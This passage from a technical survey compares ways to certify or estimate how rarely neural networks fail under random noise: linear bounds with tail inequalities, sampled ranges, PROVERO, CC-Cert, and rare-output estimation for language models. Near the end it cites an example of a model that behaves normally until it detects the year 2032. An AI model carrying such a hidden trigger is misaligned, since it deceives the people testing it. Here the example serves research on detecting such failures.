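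Li and colleagues obtained gaps of 8 to 65 percentage points on a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs. They acknowledge that their method suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case. Even their smallest gap on any network, 1.35 percentage points, is 135 times a failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

### Ranges that may fail

Narrower pre-activation ranges can tighten the relaxation without splitting the problem into cases. The usual range covers every input in the region, including corners that random noise almost never reaches. When a probabilistic guarantee is enough, the verifier can use a narrower range that the pre-activation falls outside with small probability, and add that probability to the failure bound.

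In the toy network, h2 can reach ±10ε. If we allow h2 to leave a narrower range with half the permitted probability of 10⁻⁴, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range of ±4.60ε, counting both tails, and the chord's offset falls from 5ε to 2.30ε. The other half covers the chance that the new lower function, 1 − 2.30ε − 0.5·h2, is negative. This requires a deduction of 2.23ε, so the certificate holds when 1 − 2.30ε ≥ 2.23ε, or up to ε = 0.22. That is nearly as good as splitting h2. The narrower range also raises the ε at which the lower function reaches zero at the nominal input from 0.2 to 0.43.

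The same idea works in deeper networks. The verifier goes through the layers in order, computes linear bounds for each pre-activation using the narrower ranges of earlier layers, and applies the tail inequality to get the next range. If any neuron leaves its range, consider the earliest layer where this happens. All the linear bounds up to that point are valid, so one of them must have left the range too, and the tail inequality already limits the probability of that. Therefore

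failure probability ≤ P(g_L < 0) + the sum of the probabilities allowed for the ranges.

Each term in the sum uses the original noise. If we instead calculated the first term only over the inputs for which every range holds, the noise on different pixels would generally no longer be independent, so Hoeffding's inequality would not apply.

Covering many neurons widens each neuron's range only moderately. If 4,096 neurons share an allowance of 5 × 10⁻⁵ across both ends of their ranges, each end gets about 6 × 10⁻⁹ and Hoeffding's factor is 6.15. For a first-layer neuron with equally large weights on all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the worst-case factor is 28, so the new range is more than four times narrower. For a convolutional neuron that depends on nine pixels, the worst-case factor is at most 3, so the verifier should keep the worst-case range, which uses none of the allowance.

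### Estimating the ranges from samples

Another way to get narrow ranges is to observe them on sampled inputs. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, which draws random inputs uniformly from the region, runs the network on them, and records the smallest and largest pre-activation of each neuron. These ranges replace the usual ones in CROWN or a similar verifier, and the rest of the linear bound calculation is unchanged.

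A sampled range is usually too narrow because the sample does not include the true extremes. Marzari and colleagues give two guarantees that address this problem, and the probability means something different in each.

One guarantee comes from a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. With confidence 1 − Rⁿ, at least a fraction R of the region lies on the correct side of the most extreme of n sampled values. For R = 0.999, 4,603 samples give 99% confidence. Marzari and colleagues apply this formula to the whole range, but it covers only one end of that range. Covering both ends with 99% confidence takes about 6,600 samples at the same R.

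Marzari and colleagues regard this guarantee as weaker than PROVEN's because it leaves out part of the region. But if the noise is uniform, the missing fraction is the probability that the noise falls in the part left out, so we can add it to the failure bound. Making this fraction small takes many samples. For 1,000 neurons, their formula requires about 11.5 million samples per neuron to cover 99.9% of the region with 99% confidence. With the 350,000 samples they use in most experiments, it covers about 97%, and the missing 3% is far above 10⁻⁴.

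The other guarantee covers the whole region. Marzari and colleagues widen each sampled range by a correction based on the spacing between the most extreme values, using extreme value theory, which studies the largest and smallest values in random samples. If each end of a range is wrong with probability at most p, all m neurons have correct ranges with probability at least 1 − 2mp. They set this probability to at least 99% and then apply the ordinary worst-case certificate. The 99% is therefore statistical confidence that the region contains no harmful input at all, whereas PROVEN's 99.99% is a probability over the noise.

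This confidence depends on an assumption about the shape of each pre-activation's tail, and the theory behind it is exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity. The correction may have to extrapolate far beyond the sampled values. In the toy network, 350,000 uniform samples would typically reach only about ±2.6ε for h2, whose true range is ±10ε. Marzari and colleagues also give a two-input example in which the correction, applied directly to the network's output, estimates a maximum of 18.83, while the exact maximum is 18.89. In their full method, the linear relaxation adds slack that raises the upper bound to 24.3, and this slack can hide a small error in the ranges.

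They compared average certified radii over ten images per network. The PROVEN figures come from the 2019 paper, which probably used different images, since its CROWN average for the two-layer ReLU network is 0.0316, compared with 0.0357 in this comparison.

| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0558 |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0665 |
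| MNIST, 4 × 1,024, sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0217 | 0.0551 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048, ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0047 |

PT-LiRPA and PROVEN are almost equal on the two-layer ReLU network, but PT-LiRPA's radii are 1.9 to 3.3 times larger on the deeper networks in the table. This is consistent with errors in the ranges accumulating with depth, because sampling measures each layer directly and avoids the errors of earlier relaxations. Sampling helps less when the verifier's own ranges are already tight, but on the two-layer ReLU network it still increased the radii of newer verifiers such as α-CROWN by a factor of at least 1.5.

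Sampling took less than half a second in total for each network. The full search for the largest radius took longer than with CROWN alone, for example 82 seconds instead of 26 on the 5 × 2,048 network. Marzari and colleagues attribute the extra time to the larger radii.

For one MNIST image, they also calculated the exact range of all ten outputs. The bounds from α-CROWN with sampled ranges enclosed the exact range every time and were tighter than those from α-CROWN alone. This is reassuring, but one image is not enough to confirm a 99% confidence level.

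### The tail inequality matters again

Splitting and narrower ranges raise or remove the limit that the relaxation places on the radius, so a better tail inequality can help more. The table shows the effect on the toy network for uniform noise and a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. The last column uses the sub-Gaussian bound with the variance of uniform noise, ε²/3.

| Linear bounds for the toy network | Hoeffding | Uniform-noise bound |
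|---|---|---|
| Original chord | 0.140 | 0.160 |
| Chord over a narrower range for h2 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| One split on h2 | 0.233 | 0.40 |

With the original chord, the better inequality increases the radius by 14%. After either repair, it increases the radius by 73%, the full factor of √3 by which the two inequalities differ.

After the split, the lower function no longer drops as ε grows, so the certified radius is inversely proportional to the factor in the tail inequality. With a narrower range, the better inequality reduces both the chord's offset and the final deduction for noise. For two-valued noise, where Hoeffding's constant cannot be improved, the split certifies a radius of 0.233, while the true limit is 0.28.

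## How the bounds compare with sampling, and how far they scale

A sampling method adds random noise to an input, runs the network, and counts how often the answer changes. Suppose the failure probability is above some limit p. The chance that N independent trials produce no failures is then less than (1 − p)ᴺ. If we want to claim "at most p" with a chance of at most α of being wrong, we need (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ α, which is roughly

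N ≥ ln(1/α)/p.

For p = 10⁻⁴ and 99.99% statistical confidence (α = 10⁻⁴), the formula gives about 92,000 trials, regardless of the number of layers, neurons or inputs. The same number is enough to test against every rival class at once, with correlated noise, and with pixels clipped to the valid range, all of which take extra work with PROVEN.

Higher confidence takes few extra trials. If we certify 10,000 images at 99.99% confidence each, up to one certificate could be false on average. Doubling the trials to 184,000 per image reduces this average to at most 0.0001.

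In the toy network with uniform noise, 92,000 trials at ε = 0.38 would produce no failures about nine times in ten. Linear bounds with Hoeffding's inequality certify only ε = 0.140, while the true limit is 0.49. But after one split on h2, the uniform-noise bound certifies ε = 0.40 with certainty, so sampling has no inherent advantage in tightness. More trials bring sampling closer to the true limit, because a million trials support the same statement even if about 60 fail. We have to fix the number of trials in advance, or correct for stopping early.

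The number of trials that sampling needs is inversely proportional to p, so a limit of 10⁻⁹ takes about 9.2 billion trials. An analytical bound takes the same computing time for 10⁻⁹ as for 10⁻⁴, because only Hoeffding's factor changes, from 4.29 to 6.44. The larger factor lowers the certified radius in the toy network from 0.140 to 0.122.

Billions of trials are feasible for small networks. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran small language models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to obtain reference probabilities. In a sample of that size, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ still occurs only about four times on average.

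### Scenario optimisation and PROVEN

Anderson and Sojoudi use scenario optimisation, a technique from control theory that replaces a condition on a probability with conditions on random samples. For one rival class, the method reduces to a simple rule: draw N noisy inputs and take the smallest margin among them. If

N ≥ (2/p)(ln(1/α) + 1),

then with confidence 1 − α, the margin is at least this smallest value with probability 1 − p. A positive result certifies the network, and its size shows how much room is left.

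For p = 0.001 and α = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives 25,026 samples, while direct counting needs only about 11,500. The formula requires more because the theorem also covers harder problems, such as fitting a region with several adjustable parameters around the outputs. Anderson and Sojoudi used the theorem this way on a control system in which random faults removed communication links, and 581 samples were enough for a 95% guarantee.

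The table compares the rule with PROVEN as the noise increases. The results are for an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, averaged over ten images. The PROVEN column gives a lower limit that the margin should exceed with probability 99.9%.

| Noise radius | PROVEN's lower limit | Smallest sampled margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 68.9 | 36.9 |
| 0.024 | 44.1 | 36.0 |
| 0.05 | −111 | 34.3 |
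| 0.1 | −729 | 31.1 |
| 0.5 | −6,872 | 6.9 |

PROVEN's limit becomes negative between 0.024 and 0.05 and then falls steeply, while the sampled margin is still positive at 0.5.

The two columns in the first row cannot describe the same margins. At radius 0.01, the sampled margins barely vary and the smallest of just 101 samples averages 37.1, so a valid lower limit could not be near 69. The two calculations may have used different rival classes or scales. The signs are still informative because they agree with the radii that PROVEN certifies elsewhere.

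*Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, used binary search to find the largest certified radius. The table gives its average certified radii for ReLU networks with uniform noise, an allowed failure probability of 0.001 and one randomly chosen rival class.

| MNIST network | PROVEN radius | Sampled radius | PROVEN time | Sampling time |
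|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 | 0.049 | 0.350 | 0.04 s | 77 s |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.055 | 0.607 | 0.9 s | 214 s |
| 3 × 1,024 | 0.035 | 0.645 | 22 s | 363 s |
| 4 × 1,024 | 0.013 | 0.569 | 67 s | 535 s |

For the four-layer network, the sampled radius is 44 times PROVEN's. The sampled radius changes little with depth, so the deeper networks resist random noise about as well as the shallow ones. PROVEN's radius, however, falls by three quarters between two layers and four. This difference is strong evidence that PROVEN's small radii in deep networks come from loose bounds.

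The sampled radii for the larger networks exceed half the brightness range, so many of the noisy pixels are outside the valid range. The search also draws new samples at each radius it tries, and each try has its own chance of a false certificate. With α = 10⁻⁵ per try and 20 tries, the combined chance could reach 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is still small.

A certificate that allows no failures is also conservative. When Anderson and Sojoudi tested the certified radii on one image with more than 48,000 new samples, the estimated failure probability was at most 0.00006 for every network, well below the permitted 0.001.

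They also tested linear classifiers, for which the linear bounds are exact, so any looseness comes from the tail inequality. With 1,000 inputs and 500 classes, PROVEN certified an average radius of 0.093 and sampling certified 0.148. But PROVEN used Hoeffding's inequality, and the sub-Gaussian bound for uniform noise would increase its radius by a factor of √3 to 0.161, which is larger than the sampled radius and holds with certainty. With the same change, PROVEN's radius would exceed the sampled radius for all four sizes of linear classifier they tested.

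Linear bounds can also make sampling faster. Anderson and Sojoudi keep the first few layers of a network, replace the deeper ones with a linear lower bound, and sample from the resulting shallower network. In tests on random networks with up to 25 layers, keeping a fixed number of layers cut the sampling time by a factor of nearly 100. They report a small loss in the certified margin, but the networks had ten inputs, so the result may not carry over to images.

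### PROVERO's tests for large networks

When the failure probability is far from the limit, a few samples are enough to show which side it is on. PROVERO, a tool introduced in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020), uses this. The user chooses a limit θ, a tolerance η and a confidence level. PROVERO first tests whether the probability is far below θ or far above θ + η. If these tests fail, it halves the intervals and tests again, and it runs the test that needs the most samples only if the easier ones fail. It divides the permitted error among all the tests, so repeated testing does not weaken the confidence.

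For a limit of 0.1, a tolerance of 0.001 and 99% confidence, a direct estimate takes more than 55 million samples. If the true probability is 0.3, PROVERO can answer "no" after 4,246 samples.

A "yes" from PROVERO supports only the claim that the failure probability is at most θ + η, where θ is the nominal limit. In one set of tests on MNIST networks, Baluta and colleagues used θ = 10⁻⁴ and η = 10⁻³, so a "yes" meant at most 1.1 × 10⁻³, eleven times the nominal limit. PROVERO used an average of 80,424 samples in these tests. About 4,200 samples without a failure would support the same claim at 99% confidence, but a network with a failure probability of exactly 10⁻⁴ would fail that simpler test about a third of the time. With its extra samples, PROVERO usually accepts such a network.

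Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on 38 networks, including five ImageNet classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units. It gave a definite answer in more than 95% of cases on the MNIST networks and more than 98% on the ImageNet networks. For VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, it used about 660,000 samples per image, which takes roughly 33 minutes at the reported speed.

Across images, the largest radius at which PROVERO would accept an image with θ = 0.001 correlated with the smallest perturbation that an attack needed. The average correlation was 0.86 for one standard attack and 0.84 for another. Images that resist random noise better therefore tend to resist attacks better, although the two radii can differ greatly.

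Because PROVERO only needs to run the network, it also works when the network is random. Baluta and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with a noise layer at five times the radius of its worst-case certificate. PROVERO accepted it with θ = η = 0.01, which supports a failure probability of at most 2%.

### CC-Cert and the price of a small sample

The Cramér-Chernoff method needs the average of an exponential. PROVEN bounds this average using the limits of the noise. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) estimates it from samples instead, so it needs no linear bounds and can test rotations, blurs and changes in brightness.

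*Bounding the Probability of Misclassification with Linear Output Bounds and Concentration Inequalities* defines Z as the largest change in any class's predicted probability. If Z is less than half the gap between the two highest probabilities, the predicted class cannot change. The paper bounds P(Z ≥ d), where d is this half-gap, using the average of exp(tZ) for some t > 0.

They estimate the average from 200 random transformations and choose the best of 500 values of t. They repeat this 30 times, take the largest of the 30 bounds and divide it by 0.9 as a safety factor. From these 6,000 trials, they report failure probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰. If all 6,000 trials succeed, counting alone would show only that the failure probability is at most 0.15%, with 99.99% confidence.

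The smaller figures depend on the assumption that exp(tZ) has a positively skewed distribution with a standard deviation about equal to its mean. Samples cannot confirm this when a few unseen cases dominate the mean. Suppose a classifier's output stays the same under almost every transformation but changes completely with probability 10⁻⁴. There is a 55% chance that none of the 6,000 trials includes a failure. The calculation would then put the failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰, at least a million times too low.

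The assumption is hard to satisfy even for a Gaussian variable. When the best t gives a bound of 10⁻⁴, the standard deviation of the exponential is about 10,000 times its mean. A smaller t can make the two equal, but then the bound reaches 10⁻⁴ only when the threshold is 11.5 standard deviations above the variable's mean, compared with 4.29 for the best t.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier with standard training and rotations of up to 10°, Pautov and colleagues certified 71.0% of 500 images at a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and 64.6% at 10⁻¹⁰. The classifier was correct at every rotation on a grid of test angles for 73.4% of the images. For combined changes in scale and brightness, they certified 10.4% of images at 10⁻¹⁰, but the classifier was correct at every grid setting for only 10.2%. If both figures use the same images, at least one certified image failed at a grid setting. Some neighbouring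 settings would almost certainly fail too, so that image's failure probability is unlikely to be below 10⁻¹⁰.

### Simulating rare failures

Rare-event simulation estimates small probabilities by splitting one rare event into several more common ones. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁹ is the product of nine stages with probability 0.1 each. In adaptive multilevel splitting, the program starts with random noisy inputs, keeps those closest to a failure, copies them and moves the copies randomly without letting them get further from failure. It repeats this until the inputs fail, then multiplies the proportions it kept at each stage.

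*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) credits Webb and colleagues (2019) with applying this method to image classifiers. *PRBench* (Zhang and colleagues) describes later estimators by Tit and colleagues (2023), which also use the network's internals, as more efficient.

Under ideal conditions, multilevel splitting is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average, but a single estimate can still be far too low, for instance if every copy moves towards one group of failures and misses another. Baluta and colleagues point out that Webb's method lacks the kind of confidence guarantee PROVERO gives, so it is better suited to estimating a failure rate than to certifying one.

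### Where linear bounds stop

For small networks, linear bounds take less computation than sampling. A verifier needs roughly one backward pass per neuron, so a network with a few thousand neurons takes much less work than the 92,000 trials needed for sampling. VGG16 has about 15 million hidden units, so the full calculation would take around 160 passes for every sampling trial. If the limit on the probability of misclassification were 10⁻⁹, linear bounds would again need less computation than sampling, but they would have to be tight enough to certify something.

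Memory is another obstacle to scaling. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed nearly 27 gigabytes to bound a network built around a layer with less than 2% as many neurons as VGG16.

In 2020, Baluta and colleagues put the limit for methods based on linear approximation at about 80,000 hidden units. ERAN, a leading worst-case verifier at the time, timed out on all five of their ImageNet networks and was inconclusive for more than half of the MNIST images at radii above 0.05. Verifiers have improved since, but probabilistic certificates still come from fairly small networks. In 2025, BaB-prob resolved only a third of its problems on a four-layer convolutional CIFAR-10 network. The largest networks in the published PT-LiRPA comparison with PROVEN had five layers of 2,048 neurons.

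Transformers, the networks behind most language models, add a different source of looseness because their attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. If each number can vary by ±r around its nominal value, any linear function that lies below their product over the whole range must be at least r² too low at the nominal point. An attention score typically adds many such products. With 64 products and r = 0.5, bounding each one separately makes the lower bound on the score at least 16 too low, or 2 after the usual division by √64. The next step exponentiates the score, which turns an error of 2 into a factor of 7.4.

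At r = 0.1 the error in the score is only 0.08, so the bounds can be useful for small noise in the first layer. In later layers, the ranges widen and the error grows with the square of their width. Current verifiers support multiplication and softmax, so they can run the calculation on small transformers, but the bounds are likely to be very loose for deep ones.

Text also lacks a natural noise radius. A language model converts each token, which is a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Replacing one token with another can change every number in its embedding. A region that contains every possible replacement also contains many lists that match no token, and the verifier has to bound the network's output on all of them.

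Hoeffding's inequality could still work if the tokens were random and independent, because each position would add one bounded, independent term to the lower function. But the region would have to cover the whole vocabulary, which is 48,262 tokens even in the small models that Parulekar and Liu studied. If only a few words in the prompt were random, there would be too few independent terms for the inequality to improve on the worst case.

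### Estimates for language models

Researchers therefore estimate rare probabilities in language models without proving bounds on them. Wu and Hilton estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top prediction for the next token. They tested estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using tokens with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and allowed each method 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) model runs. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would have less than a 1% chance of seeing an event with probability 10⁻⁷.

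Importance sampling draws more of the inputs that favour the target token, then weights each input to correct for the change. An input drawn 1,000 times as often as under the original distribution counts for a thousandth of a normal sample. The estimate can be unbiased, but Parulekar and Liu found that for the rarest tokens the method often finds no input that produces the token and returns zero.

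Another approach, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. It splits each recorded activation into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It then pairs every first part with every remainder, so 2¹⁶ activations give 2³² combinations. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, but the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, QLD tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

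Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than the activation methods, and both did better than ordinary sampling. They argue that stronger guarantees about worst-case behaviour will need new methods.

Parulekar and Liu apply multilevel splitting to the activations. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the recorded activations, then move in stages towards activations that produce the target token. The estimate can be unbiased only if the fitted distribution is accurate. They traced some severe underestimates, most visibly for hexadecimal text, to a poor fit in the tails.

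The best method depends on how heavily each kind of error is weighted. When overestimates and underestimates were weighted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method did best on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer one. QLD did better when underestimates were weighted much more heavily. Its overestimates are a useful precaution in a safety test, but it isn't guaranteed to overestimate every time.

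Other work estimates different quantities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's randomness produces a harmful answer. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell, Singhal and colleagues steer a copy of the model towards unsafe answers and use importance sampling to correct for the steering. Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk for many prompts and extrapolate to the more extreme prompts likely to appear at larger scale. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still at an early stage.

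*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) argues that white-box methods are more promising than black-box ones for rare catastrophic failures. Its example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests would miss the change unless they happened to include convincing evidence of the date, but the rule that triggers it must be somewhere in the weights.

Parulekar and Liu describe a method by Wu and colleagues (2026) for making estimates without samples. It tracks cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution's shape, through the layers of wide, randomly initialised networks with Gaussian inputs. The method can be more accurate than sampling, including for rare events, but the results do not cover trained transformers.

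### Guarantees, cost and size

The table compares the main approaches. The figures for counting assume 99.99% confidence and no failures.

| Approach | Guarantee | Main cost | Smallest probability supported | Access | Largest networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds with a tail inequality | Certain, if the noise model is right | About one backward pass per neuron | No lower limit | Weights | Seven-layer convolutional network |
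| Counting failures | Statistical confidence | One run per sample | About 9.2/N for N samples | Runs only | Any network that we can run often enough |
| PROVERO | Statistical confidence, with a tolerance | Up to hundreds of thousands of runs per image | θ + η; 1.1 × 10⁻³ in the strictest tests | Runs only | 50 million hidden units |
| CC-Cert | Depends on an assumption about the tail | 6,000 runs per image | 10⁻¹⁰ reported, under that assumption | Runs and class probabilities | CIFAR-10 classifiers |
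| Rare-output estimates for language models | None | About 65,000 runs in Wu and Hilton's tests | Estimates down to 10⁻⁹, no proof | Usually gradients or activations | Four-layer transformers |
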